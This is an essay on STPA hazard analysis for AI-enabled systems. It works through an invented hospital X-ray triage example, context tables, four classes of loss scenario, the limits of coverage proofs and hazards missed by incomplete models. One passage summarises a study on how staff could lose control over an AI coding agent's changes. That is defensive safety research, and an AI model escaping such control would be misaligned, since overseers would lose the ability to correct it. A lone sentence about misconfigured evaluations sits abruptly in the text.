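# Completeness and probability in STPA hazard analysis of AI-enabled systems

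## How STPA works and what it leaves open

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use, preferably before building a system, to work out how it could injure people or cause some other serious loss. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems that depend heavily on software. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) described the method in two steps, and the later handbook for practitioners by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides it into four. In March 2025, SAE International published the first STPA standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*, which keeps the four steps. According to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025), practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on it.

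Analysts now also apply STPA to AI-enabled systems, which combine people, equipment and software and use a learned component for at least one function. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports three case studies of such systems, whose learned components range from linear regression to generative models, and concludes that STPA's basic steps apply with a few adaptations.

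A hypothetical example with invented figures illustrates the steps. A hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day. Software with a learned component marks each scan urgent or routine, and radiologists read the urgent ones first. The hospital requires a radiologist to read any scan that shows an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, within one hour. A scan on the routine list waits about six hours.

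### Accidents as inadequate control

STPA rests on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory whose central claim is that accidents come from inadequate control. A system stays safe only if certain constraints on its behaviour hold, such as two aircraft keeping a minimum distance apart or a reactive chemical not touching water. Each constraint needs an enforcer, which may be a physical interlock, a computer, an operating procedure, a manager or a regulator. If enforcement is missing or too weak, a loss can follow even when every part worked as designed.

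Leveson's best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, and its software had to shut them down when sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. This noise was normal, but the software requirements did not include it. The software engineers had also set this part of the program to start early, to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the noise as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson says no component failed, since the legs and the software both met their specifications. She calls it a component interaction accident and argues that making components more reliable does nothing to prevent such accidents.

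Her verdict depends on her definition of failure, under which a component fails only when it does not meet its requirements. Someone who counts a bad requirement as a failure would describe the same accident differently. Either way, inspecting the legs alone or the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

A controller, human or automated, also needs some representation of the process it controls, which Leveson calls the process model. A simple thermostat's process model holds the current temperature, the target and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. Feedback keeps the model up to date. When the model doesn't match reality, a controller can give a harmful command for what look like good reasons. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because the crewman responsible for closing them was asleep in his cabin.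 The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position, so he assumed they were shut. The ferry capsized and 193 people died. In STAMP terms, the captain's process model was wrong, and the ship's design gave him no feedback to correct it.

Older methods of hazard analysis start from failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component could fail and traces the consequences. In fault tree analysis, the analyst works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of events that would produce it. Both can yield a probability for the whole system if the analyst has failure rates for the parts. Leveson and Thomas object that this calculation is valid only if components behave independently, act the same in isolation as in the whole, and fail at random. Those assumptions suit pumps and relays much better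 than software and people. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted one cell venting in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The criticism applies less to fault trees themselves than to how analysts fill them in, and Leveson faults them only "if they focus on component failure". STPA considers a wider range of causes but doesn't produce a number.

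### Step one: losses and hazards

The analysis begins with the people who have a stake in the system and with what they cannot accept. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Death and injury are the obvious cases, but the handbook's examples also include environmental damage, a failed mission, leaked information and dissatisfied customers. For the hospital, one loss is enough:

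- **L-1:** A patient suffers harm from delayed treatment.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The distinction between hazard and loss follows from what designers can influence. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction or move the nearest city, though both may decide how many people die. They can do something about the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The hospital's hazard is similar:

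- **H-1:** A patient with an urgent finding waits beyond the safe limit for a radiologist to read the scan. [L-1]

The tag in brackets records which loss the hazard can lead to, and every later entry has a similar link. H-1 does not always end in harm: one patient with a collapsed lung may wait five hours and recover fully, while another deteriorates after two. The hazard has occurred in both cases, because a hazard is defined as a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the hospital's control.

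H-1 also names no component. "The software misses a collapsed lung" and "too few radiologists on duty" are possible causes of the hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes at this stage because an analyst who starts with one tends to overlook the others. They also advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them, since the hazards should define what "unsafe" means for this system. Inverting a hazard gives a system-level constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. For H-1, the constraint is that a radiologist must read every scan with an urgent finding within one hour.

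### Step two: the control structure

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a model of the system as controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. Controllers with more authority appear higher in the diagram, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The diagram shows functional relationships rather than physical connections, so an arrow can represent a doctor's phone call or a data cable. An arrow means only that a channel exists. The sender may not send the right command through it, and the recipient may not obey.

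For the hospital, a first version might have four controllers:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology management | Radiologists and their workload | Sets the safe limit; rosters staff | Monthly report of waiting times for scans marked urgent |
| Software | The reading lists | Marks a scan urgent; marks a scan routine | The image and the request form |
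| Radiologist | The ward doctor's next decision | Reports on the scan; telephones the ward about urgent findings | The image and its place in the list |
| Ward doctor | The patient's treatment | Starts, changes or stops treatment | The radiologist's report; the patient's condition |

In this hospital the software's mark decides which list a scan joins, with no person in between, so it makes sense to treat the mark as a control action, although one could object that the software only informs the radiologists. Leveson and Thomas think that a mistake in this classification usually matters little. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it in the third step, but the fourth step covers wrong or late feedback and should lead to the same scenarios.

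Drawing the structure can expose flaws before any further analysis. Management's monthly report covers only the scans that the software marked urgent. If the software marks a scan of a collapsed lung as routine and the patient waits six hours, the report omits that wait. The department could meet its one-hour target every month while H-1 kept occurring. There is also no feedback from the radiologists' findings to the software or to anyone who maintains it.

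Real control structures are larger than this. The one in *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) includes regulations, certification requirements, software updates and error reports alongside clinicians' orders and patients' symptoms. Analysts can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, but they usually start with a few boxes and add detail where needed.

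### Step three: unsafe control actions

The analysts then ask when each control action in the diagram would be dangerous. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that leads to a hazard when given or withheld in a particular context. The context matters because almost no command is dangerous in itself. For example, an aircraft should brake after landing but not halfway through a normal take-off.

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the X-ray software they come out as follows:

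| How the control action is unsafe | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|
| Not providing it leads to a hazard | Software gives no mark to a scan with an urgent finding, so the scan joins neither list |
| Providing it leads to a hazard | **Software marks scan routine when an urgent finding is present** |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Software marks a scan with an urgent finding urgent, but only after the one-hour limit has passed |
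| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a mark is a single act with no duration |

The last row matters for continuous actions. For example, an automatic brake might engage promptly at touchdown but release too soon, while the aircraft is still moving fast.

One row can hold several entries. Under "providing it", the analysts might add that the software marks scans urgent when no urgent finding is present and the urgent list is already too long to clear within the hour. Each false alarm then pushes a patient who is in danger further back. A hospital that set its software to mark scans urgent more readily, to avoid the entry in bold, would make this one more common.

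The entry in bold describes the patient's actual condition, not what the software registered. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because an entry such as "software marks scan routine because it fails to detect the finding" already contains one explanation and would lead analysts to overlook others. Inverting a UCA gives a constraint on the controller, in this case that the software must not mark a scan routine when an urgent finding is present. A programmer can often write such a constraint into the code of conventional software, but it is hard to guarantee for a learned component because no line of code defines what an urgent finding looks like.

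A UCA stays on the list even if an existing safeguard might prevent the harm, such as a ward doctor who looks at the image without waiting for the radiologist and spots the collapsed lung. Leveson and Thomas call STPA "a worst-case analysis method", and they reason that nobody would deliberately design software to give the wrong mark just because a doctor might catch it. The rule stops analysts from dismissing a problem because of a safeguard that may fail when it is needed. It also means that a UCA with four good safeguards is listed in the same way as a UCA with none.

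### Step four: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action occurs or why a safe one is not carried out properly. A controller may act unsafely because it breaks down, its decision rule is poor, another controller gives it a bad instruction, or its process model is wrong. The handbook illustrates a wrong process model with an aircraft's automatic brake. During a landing, the anti-skid function can briefly bring the measured wheel speed to zero. The brake controller's process model then shows the aircraft as stopped, so the controller does not brake. The sensor reported the wheel speed correctly, but the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. In the handbook's example of a safe action that does not take effect, the brakes engage on a wet runway, but the wheels slide over the water and the aircraft does not slow down.

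Some scenarios arise from a case that nobody considered. Leveson describes a missile-interceptor system whose computer enabled a launch when operators gave a "weapons free" command and the system held at least one active radar track. Any of three conditions would make a track inactive, but operators could switch off each condition. With all three off, no track would ever become inactive, so an accidental "weapons free" command could enable a launch with no threat in the sky.

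For the hospital, a scenario behind the UCA "software marks scan routine when an urgent finding is present" could read like this:

> A patient has a partly collapsed lung and is too ill to stand, so the hospital takes the X-ray with the patient lying down. Nearly all the scans in the software's training data were of standing patients. The score for an urgent finding falls below the threshold on this image, so the software marks the scan routine. The scan joins the routine list, where the wait is six hours. The ward doctor hears nothing within the hour and assumes the scan showed nothing urgent. Treatment starts too late to prevent harm.

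As with the Mars lander, no component failed. The software ran as its developers built it, and the radiologists read the scans in the agreed order. Two controllers had wrong process models, and the first error led to the second because the ward doctor treated silence as information. Listing only "unrepresentative training data" as a cause would have missed this. Leveson and Thomas say that listing single factors is the most common mistake in this step and reduces the analysis to an FMEA. The full scenario also suggests remedies other than retraining the software. The hospital could send every scan of a patient lying down straight to the urgent list, or show ward doctors whether a radiologist has read the scan.

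### Is anything missing, and what matters most?

The four steps give the hospital a set of UCAs and scenarios, each linked to H-1 and L-1. People will want to know whether this list is complete before they decide what to do with it. The four steps do not directly show whether it is, because the analysts derived every entry from a control structure they drew themselves. The hospital's structure has no row for the software supplier, so nothing in the list concerns an update that changes how the software marks scans. Some omissions result from the type of model. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relations, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread.

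The other question is which entries deserve attention first, and it becomes pressing once a system reaches a realistic size. Crombie (2025) reports an STPA of a language-processing system that produced 69 scenarios for unsafe control actions, 86 for other causes, and more than 100 proposed mitigations. Few projects can carry out 100 mitigations at once. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to, which helps when some entries threaten lives and others only a schedule, but not in the case of the hospital, where every entry leads to the same loss.

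Leveson and Thomas deliberately do not estimate how likely each scenario is. They argue that nobody can know the probability of a hazard before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. They also report seeing teams on real projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely, only to find plausible scenarios for them using STPA. The 2025 standard deals with risk estimation in an appendix. This caution is well founded, but the hospital still has to choose what to fix. It may have money this year either to change how it handles scans of patients lying down or to shorten an urgent list full of false alarms, and its STPA gives it no way to tell which would protect more patients from harm.

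## What STPA can list completely

Part of an STPA can be complete in a strict sense. Once analysts have fixed the controllers, control actions and conditions they will consider, there are only finitely many combinations, and a team or a computer can go through them all. Analysts originally had only the four general types to guide their search for UCAs. In his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, John Thomas (2013) gave every UCA a fixed form and used it to develop a procedure for searching all the combinations.

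### The formal parts of a UCA

Thomas writes a UCA as a four-tuple, (SC, T, CA, Co). For the X-ray software, one such tuple is:

- **SC**, the source controller: the software
- **T**, the type: not provided
- **CA**, the control action: mark scan urgent
- **Co**, the context: an urgent finding is present

This includes the earlier UCA, "software marks scan routine when an urgent finding is present", because a scan marked routine lacks the urgent mark. It also includes a scan that gets no mark.

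A context is a combination of conditions. Each condition pairs a variable, such as "urgent finding present", with one of its two or more possible values, and no variable appears twice in a context. Thomas lists nine properties that a UCA must have. The first eight only require that each part comes from the right list and that the context is well formed, so a computer can generate every tuple that has them. The ninth requires that the action, given or withheld in that context, can cause one of the system's hazards. Judging this takes knowledge of how the system behaves.

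The formal definition has only two types of UCA, "provided" and "not provided", while the handbook has four. For a single command in a single context, these two cover every possibility. Thomas handles timing by adding columns for "too early" and "too late", and he handles duration by treating "stop opening the doors" as a separate command. This second choice led to a new type in STPA, "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after the procedure revealed UCAs that earlier analyses had missed.

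The fixed form also makes vague entries more useful. Thomas rewrites "Robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, so an engineer knows what to prevent.

### Filling a context table

A context table has one row for each combination of values. For each row, the analysts decide whether giving the command, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be hazardous. If the variables have n₁, n₂, … nₖ possible values and t types apply, the number of cells to fill is:

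n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ × t

Suppose the hospital's analysts choose three yes/no variables: whether an urgent finding is present, whether the image quality is adequate, and whether the software's training data included scans from this type of scanner. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The software can withhold the urgent mark, give it, or give it too late. It cannot give the mark too early, because it needs the image first, and a mark has no duration, so it cannot stop too soon or last too long. With three types in each of 8 contexts, the table has 24 cells. The hospital and the table are invented.

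| Urgent finding present? | Image quality adequate? | Scanner type seen in training? | Urgent mark withheld | Urgent mark given | Urgent mark given too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hazard | No hazard | Hazard |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hazard | No hazard | Hazard |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hazard | No hazard | Hazard |
| Yes | No | No | Hazard | No hazard | Hazard |
| No | Yes | Yes | No hazard | Depends on urgent list | Depends on urgent list |
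| No | Yes | No | No hazard | Depends on urgent list | Depends on urgent list |
| No | No | Yes | No hazard | Depends on urgent list | Depends on urgent list |
| No | No | No | No hazard | Depends on urgent list | Depends on urgent list |

Eight cells have no definite answer because a false alarm is hazardous only when the urgent list is already too long, and the table has no variable for that condition. Adding it as a fourth variable gives 16 contexts and 48 cells, each with a definite answer.

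The new variable also exposes a gap in the design. Thomas points out that a controller can avoid a hazardous context only if its process model includes the variables that define that context. The X-ray software receives the image and the request form, and neither contains the length of the urgent list. The hospital would have to send the software the list's length or make someone responsible for keeping the list short.

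Thomas uses the finished tables to look for contexts in which no action is safe. Let HP(h, c, a, x) be true when hazard h results from controller c giving command a in context x, and let HNP(h, c, a, x) be true when h results from c withholding it. Let R(c, a, x) be true when the design requires c to give a in context x. A safe design has to satisfy two rules for every hazard:

- HP(h, c, a, x) ⇒ not R(c, a, x)
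- HNP(h, c, a, x) ⇒ R(c, a, x)

If giving the command and withholding it are both hazardous in the same context, no R can satisfy both rules. In the larger hospital table, this happens when a scan shows an urgent finding and the urgent list is already too long. The patient waits six hours if the scan isn't marked urgent, but marking it lengthens the list, so someone on it waits more than one hour. Better software would not solve this, but adding a radiologist might.

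Thomas found conflicts of this kind in a nuclear case study of a valve that isolates a steam generator, the vessel in which heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. An operator or an automatic system should close the valve if a tube inside the generator ruptures, or if the feedwater pipe or the steam line leaks. But closing it removes one of the ways the reactor loses heat, so other systems have to take over the cooling. Four variables with two values each (the tube, the feedwater pipe, the steam line and the other cooling systems) give 16 contexts. In seven of them, there is at least one rupture or leak and the other systems provide too little cooling, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous.

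After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these seven contexts. The existing controllers did not account for the other cooling systems, and some might close the valve automatically after any rupture. Thomas worded this cautiously and was studying a generalised reactor design, so the case does not prove that any particular plant had a dangerous gap. It does illustrate why going through every combination helps, since an engineer thinking about ruptures would naturally ask whether the valve closes but might never consider a rupture together with a cooling failure in another system.

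The multiplication also makes a table easy to check. In Thomas's table for leaving the valve open, the ninth row repeats the first, apparently by mistake, and the context with no leak and inadequate cooling is missing, though his text covers it. A reader with only the table could find the mistake by counting 15 distinct rows instead of the expected 16.

Tables grow quickly as analysts add detail, because each new yes/no variable doubles the number of rows. Thomas's detailed table for a train door controller has ten columns of sensor readings. Even if each column had only two possible values, there would be 1,024 contexts, and he thinks it unreasonable to ask engineers to read such a table. He proposes that engineers fill in a small table with broad variables such as "emergency" and specify separately which sensor readings count as an emergency. Software can then generate the large table and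 condense it. Engineers can also write general rules for filling a table, and a tool can report any row that no rule covers.

### Dropping the scanner

Now suppose the analysts had never thought of the scanner. The other two variables give four contexts and 12 cells, and the analysts can fill in all 12 correctly. Their answers agree with the larger table, because withholding the urgent mark endangers a patient with a collapsed lung whichever machine took the image. But half the rows in the larger table have "No" in the scanner column, which would give a team good reason to ask how the software handles images unlike those it was trained on. Nothing in the smaller table prompts that question. The hospital could buy a new type of scanner and miss collapsed lungs on its images for months, even though every cell in the table is filled in correctly.

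The missing list length was easy to notice because it left cells without an answer. Omitting the scanner type leaves no cells unanswered, because scanner type affects how likely the software is to make the mistake but not whether the mistake is hazardous.

Both tables are complete relative to the chosen model, meaning that the analysts have examined every case it can express. This completeness doesn't extend to what the model omits. Thomas calls the generated list a superset of the real UCAs and says that engineers only have to remove the entries that aren't hazardous. This is true only of UCAs that the chosen variables can express. The 12-cell table, for example, has no entry about the scanner.

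Thomas acknowledges that the method is not infallible and that it "relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values". He also makes the fair point that every method of hazard analysis depends on somebody thinking of the dangerous contexts, and a table at least makes the choice of variables explicit. A reviewer who knows about scanners can notice that a column is missing, which is much harder to do with a list of UCAs written from memory.

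He also suggests finding variables by starting from the hazard and repeatedly asking what each quantity depends on. His example is a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, where the hazard is irradiating the wrong part of the patient. The area the beam hits depends on the patient's position and the beam's target, and the patient's position depends on the position of the table and how the patient lies on it. Applied to H-1, the first pass gives the urgent finding and the waiting time. To reach the scanner, the analysts would have to ask what the software's reading of an image depends on. The procedure prompts that question, but somebody in the room would have to know that scanners differ to answer it.

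Another of Thomas's techniques could remove scanner type from the table even after an analyst had thought to include it. To shorten a table, he merges rows that have the same answer and writes "doesn't matter" under the variables that make no difference, which reduces the 16 train-door contexts to six rows. He also proposes tools that would identify variables with no effect on any answer, so that analysts can delete them. In the 24-cell table, those variables are image quality and scanner type. The shorter table would still be good enough for writing a rule about which scans need an urgent mark, but analysts who used it to look for causes in the fourth step would be missing two variables worth investigating.

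Completeness also depends on the values and the list of hazards. The values "door open" and "door closed" omit a partly open door. Thomas marks keeping the train doors shut at an ordinary stop as not hazardous because it leads to none of the hazards on his list, but that would change if annoyed passengers counted as a loss. The third and fourth rows of the hospital table show a similar case. A radiologist may open an urgent scan within the hour but find the image too poor to show the collapsed lung. The patient is still in danger, but the table has "no hazard" there because H-1 covers only how long the patient waits for the reading. The hospital would need a second hazard to include that danger.

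### Four classes of loss scenario

A context table produces UCAs without explaining why they would happen. For explanations, analysts used to work from a diagram of the control loop with possible causes written around it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal method, in which the analyst first writes four broad scenarios for each UCA and only then looks for detailed causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) presents the method as four guiding questions. For the UCA "software does not mark scan urgent when an urgent finding is present", the four scenarios are:

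| Class | What happens | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller acts unsafely although its feedback was adequate | The image clearly shows a collapsed lung, and the software does not mark the scan urgent |
| Unsafe feedback | The feedback does not adequately show the context | The lung has collapsed, but the image cuts off the part of the chest that would show it |
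| Unsafe control path | The controller gives a safe command, but the process does not properly receive it | The software marks the scan urgent, but a network fault stops the mark from reaching the reading lists |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The process receives the safe command but does not properly carry it out | The mark arrives, but the program that runs the reading lists leaves the scan on the routine list |

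Thomas presents the classes as diagrams of a control loop. They cover the loop because they follow from three yes-or-no questions. Did the controller act unsafely? If it did, was its feedback adequate? If it did not, did the process receive the right command? Every combination of answers leads to one of the four classes, so any way this loop can produce the hazard belongs in at least one of them. An accident may involve several classes at once, for example when a poor image coincides with a network fault.

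This argument applies to one loop at a time. A radiologist who doesn't open a scan at the top of the urgent list belongs to a different loop, with its own UCAs and four classes. Thomas connects the loops with a rule. If the input that misled a controller was a UCA by another controller, the analysts add it to the list from the third step and analyse it in the same way. The list never includes mistakes by a controller that was left out of the diagram.

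Below the top level, analysts need actual causes. Thomas shows how to look for them using the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook vibration in the legs for a landing. In the unsafe feedback scenario, the lander is still in the air but the touchdown signal does not show this. If the sensor has not failed, it must be behaving as specified, and it was specified to signal touchdown when vibration exceeded a certain level. The analysts can then ask the engineers what could cause that much vibration during descent. Thomas lists the unfolding of the legs and forces from the parachute opening, and leaves the list open with "Etc."

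An analyst with no knowledge of spacecraft could get from the specification to the vibration by logic, but identifying the sources of the vibration requires someone who knows the lander. Readers of the example also have the benefit of hindsight, since they already know that the legs were to blame.

The same change happens in every class. For unsafe controller behaviour, Thomas offers a general model of a controller and a lettered list of places to look. Items A to F are the controller's responsibilities, its decision rule, its process model, how it updates that model, its internal state and its other inputs, and item G is "Etc." He labels some of his examples from real projects "not a checklist". For a quicker analysis, he suggests asking specialists why the controller would act as it did, which took under 15 minutes in one project.

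For the X-ray software, the causes under this class could include training data that lacks scans of patients lying down, a threshold the hospital set too high, and a supplier's update. The new scanner could also come up here, even if the context table had no column for it, because a radiographer at the meeting might say that it produces brighter images. If no radiographer is there, the scanner may never come up, but the analysis will still have a scenario in each of the four classes.

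Thomas lists 14 evaluations of the method, in fields from nuclear power to online software, and reports that each found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. He is reporting on his own method, and the tutorial gives few details. If accurate, these results are good evidence that the earlier lists were incomplete, but much weaker evidence that the new ones are complete, because a later method could add to those too. He also says that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

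### What a proof of coverage would assume

Thomas lists as an advantage of the new method that its formal structure "can enable mathematical proofs for properties like scenario coverage". A second tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), makes the same claim and says that the broad, high-level scenarios make coverage and completeness easy to show. Neither tutorial contains a proof.

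A proof of completeness looks possible at the top level and would be fairly short. STPA assumes the worst case, so the eight cells that depend on the urgent list count as hazards, which brings the total in the 24-cell table to 16 UCAs. Each UCA has four classes of scenario, giving 64 top-level scenarios. The proof would have to show that the table has a row for every combination of values, that every hazardous cell has its four scenarios, and that the four classes cover the whole loop. A computer can check the first two, and the three yes-or-no questions establish the third.

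The table without the scanner has 8 UCAs and 32 scenarios, and the same proof shows that its coverage is complete. A certificate of full scenario coverage would therefore be equally valid for both analyses, although one of them omits the new scanner.

To get from such a proof to the claim that the hospital has found every way for H-1 to occur, one would have to assume several further things:

- The control structure includes every controller and control action that can contribute to H-1.
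- The variables include everything that matters, and their values leave no gaps.
- The analysts judged every cell correctly.
- "Adequate" feedback has a definition precise enough to apply. If two radiologists out of three would see the collapsed lung on an image, the analysts need to know whether that image counts as adequate.

The first two are claims about the hospital, and no amount of checking inside the table can establish them.

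Below the top level, even the narrower proof is impossible unless somebody can replace "Etc." with a closed list. Thomas had already written in his dissertation that full automation would require a formal model of how every component behaves, complete and accurate in everything relevant to safety. Software could then decide which of the generated actions were hazardous. He added that such models rarely exist early in a project and that models of anything other than software only approximate physical reality. A proof that covered every detailed cause would need at least such a model.

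Leveson (2019) remarks in passing, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, that "one cannot ensure completeness in any non-mathematical process". She argues for structured analysis because people tend to stop looking once they have found one plausible cause, and she expects a rigorous process such as STPA to reduce such shortcuts and lead analysts to consider possible scenarios more fully. Thomas's claim is compatible with her remark if it covers only the part of STPA that analysts can enumerate. Her remark applies in full to choosing the variables and thinking of the causes, which are not mathematical processes.

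Her sentence could also suggest that a mathematical process would ensure completeness, which is only partly true. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of software and other designs, usually qualify their claims of completeness. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2026) has a theorem of "relative completeness" for programs that run across several computers. The theorem guarantees a proof for a safety property only if one can write, in the chosen logic, a suitable condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The paper's rules for showing that one scenario covers another are reliable, but it describes them as far from complete.

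*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) comes closer to hazard analysis, though it does not use STPA. It describes software that generates test scenarios from a formal model of the aircraft's components and environment. The scenarios are certain to cover the model's states "according to the chosen notion of coverage", which might mean at least one test for each scenario the engineers want to evaluate. This is a stronger guarantee than an STPA team could give for its detailed causes, but it has the same kind of limit. If the engineers left a type of gust out of the model, no test will include it.

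Recent work has tried to automate the listing in STPA, partly because the lists get so long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that large language models help engineers write the entries. Its example is a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Four types of UCA for each action make 80 UCAs, and four kinds of scenario for each UCA make 320 loss scenarios. Dividing the contexts as finely as Thomas does would add more entries.

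In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), a program first generates every path along which a UCA could spread through the control structure, and a language model then assesses whether a plausible real situation fits each path. To keep the number manageable, the program considers only single paths that do not branch. A single path cannot represent two control actions from different controllers that combine to cause a problem. In the hospital, for example, management might roster one radiologist too few on the same day that the software produces a burst of false alarms. The radiologists could cope with either problem alone, but together they make the urgent list too long.

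In the second stage, the program can guarantee that the language model evaluates every path on the list, but not that each evaluation is correct. If the model wrongly finds that no plausible situation fits a path, designers may never consider a real danger that the program had listed.

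## How hazards are missed when the model leaves something out

STPA covers only the causes that its model can express. Leveson and Thomas therefore claim too much when they say in their handbook that it covers "all potential causal factors in losses" because it includes software and human operators. Analysts build the model in stages. The losses they list determine which states count as hazards, the hazards determine which control actions count as unsafe, and the unsafe control actions determine where they look for scenarios. Anything left out at one stage is usually missing from the later stages too, and nothing shows that it is missing. The result is an unmodelled hazard, which is a hazard, or a route to one, that the analysis cannot reveal because its model lacks something needed to express it.

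The handbook also says that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only once a system was in use. This claim is easier to accept because it can be true even if STPA misses some of them.

### Losses and boundaries

The hospital's analysis listed only one loss, harm from delayed treatment. Suppose a fold of skin on an X-ray looks like the edge of a collapsed lung, and the software marks the scan urgent. The radiologist sees the scan at the top of the urgent list, expects something serious and reports a collapsed lung. The ward doctor then inserts a drain into a healthy chest. The drain injures the patient, but no treatment was delayed, so no loss or hazard in the analysis covers the injury.

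If the hospital added harm from unnecessary treatment as a second loss, along with a corresponding hazard, every false alarm in its context table would count as hazardous, even when the urgent list was short.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* restricts its analysis in a similar way, but states the restriction openly. Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues studied a generic AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code, and asked how the staff could lose control of what the agent changes. They listed six losses from the company's point of view, such as the loss of intellectual property. They treat loss of life, or loss of human control over critical infrastructure, as losses for society, a separate stakeholder at a higher level. They concede that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse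 to produce usable requirements. Because the restriction is stated, a reader can ask for a second analysis that covers society's losses. If a team made the same choice without noticing, its list of hazards would not show readers that harms to outsiders had been left out.

Analysts can also miss hazards by drawing the system boundary too narrowly. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars were disabled during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An analysis limited to the car and its driver could cover every command to the engine and still miss this hazard. Analysts using STPA are supposed to assume the worst about the environment, but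 they can do that only for environments they have thought of.

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations, so an assumption about the limits of those tests was wrong.

### Gaps in the control structure

None of the hospital's four controllers sets the software's threshold for marking a scan urgent, so the diagram is missing the person who does. The analysts can still list "threshold too high" in the fourth step as a fact about the software, but they will not ask when raising the threshold would be unsafe or what the person raising it needs to know. An engineer might raise it to shorten an urgent list full of false alarms and never learn how many scans showing collapsed lungs then went to the routine list.

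Feedback missing from a model can be harder to notice than a person missing from it. Leveson and Thomas report an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, in which the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The obvious remedies, retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals, would not have addressed this cause. Analysts who asked pilots what information they use when braking might well have heard about speed and distance but not about a movement that pilots feel without thinking.

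Some influences are neither control actions nor feedback. The Boeing 787 had a system that opened valves to carry smoke away if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction, the unit that powered the smoke system also shut down, so the valves could not move. A control structure would show the command to open the valves, but it would not normally show that the command and the smoke depended on the same battery. Analysts could still find the connection in the fourth step by asking why the valves might not respond, if someone present knew the wiring.

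Informal contact between people is just as easy to leave out. Suppose the hospital's radiographers, who take the X-rays, walk across the corridor to fetch a radiologist whenever they see something alarming. Nobody wrote this into a procedure, so it isn't in the control structure diagram. The hospital then moves the radiologists to another building. The diagram stays the same, so an analyst comparing the versions from before and after the move would conclude that nothing relevant to safety had changed.

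A model can also miss hazards because it isn't detailed enough. The hospital's table has a single row for "radiologist", although several people share the work. At the end of a shift, one radiologist opens an urgent scan and goes home without reporting on it. The next sees that someone has opened it and assumes a report is on the way. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators*, calls this a coordination risk, in which each of two controllers assumes the other is doing the job, so nobody does it. The model can't represent this risk because it treats all the radiologists as one controller. A context table can also be too coarse, like the smaller one that lacked a column for scanner type.

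However, a model can also be too detailed for its purpose. Carlucci and colleagues used only three controllers for their STPA and treated monitoring, code review and other mechanisms as parts of larger loops. They say a full operational model would have been too dense for an exploratory study, and they ask readers to treat the results as exploratory rather than exhaustive.

### Change without an unsafe action

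When the hospital first installs the software, the ward doctors do not fully trust it, so they still look at the images it marks as routine. The software is nearly always right and the wards are busy, so over a year most of the doctors stop looking.

In an invented example, the software wrongly marks 20 scans with urgent findings as routine each month. At first the doctors open nine out of ten routine images and recognise the urgent finding half the time, so they catch 9 of the 20. A year later they open only one in ten and catch 1. The software has not changed, and no doctor has broken a rule, because looking at the images was never part of the job. But 19 patients a month now depend on the six-hour routine list, compared with 11 before.

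STPA's worst-case rule offers some protection here, since a hospital that followed it would not have relied on the doctors. But the analysis would not reveal that this informal safeguard was disappearing. The managers might also have relied on it without saying so, for example by approving the software after a trial in which very few patients were harmed.

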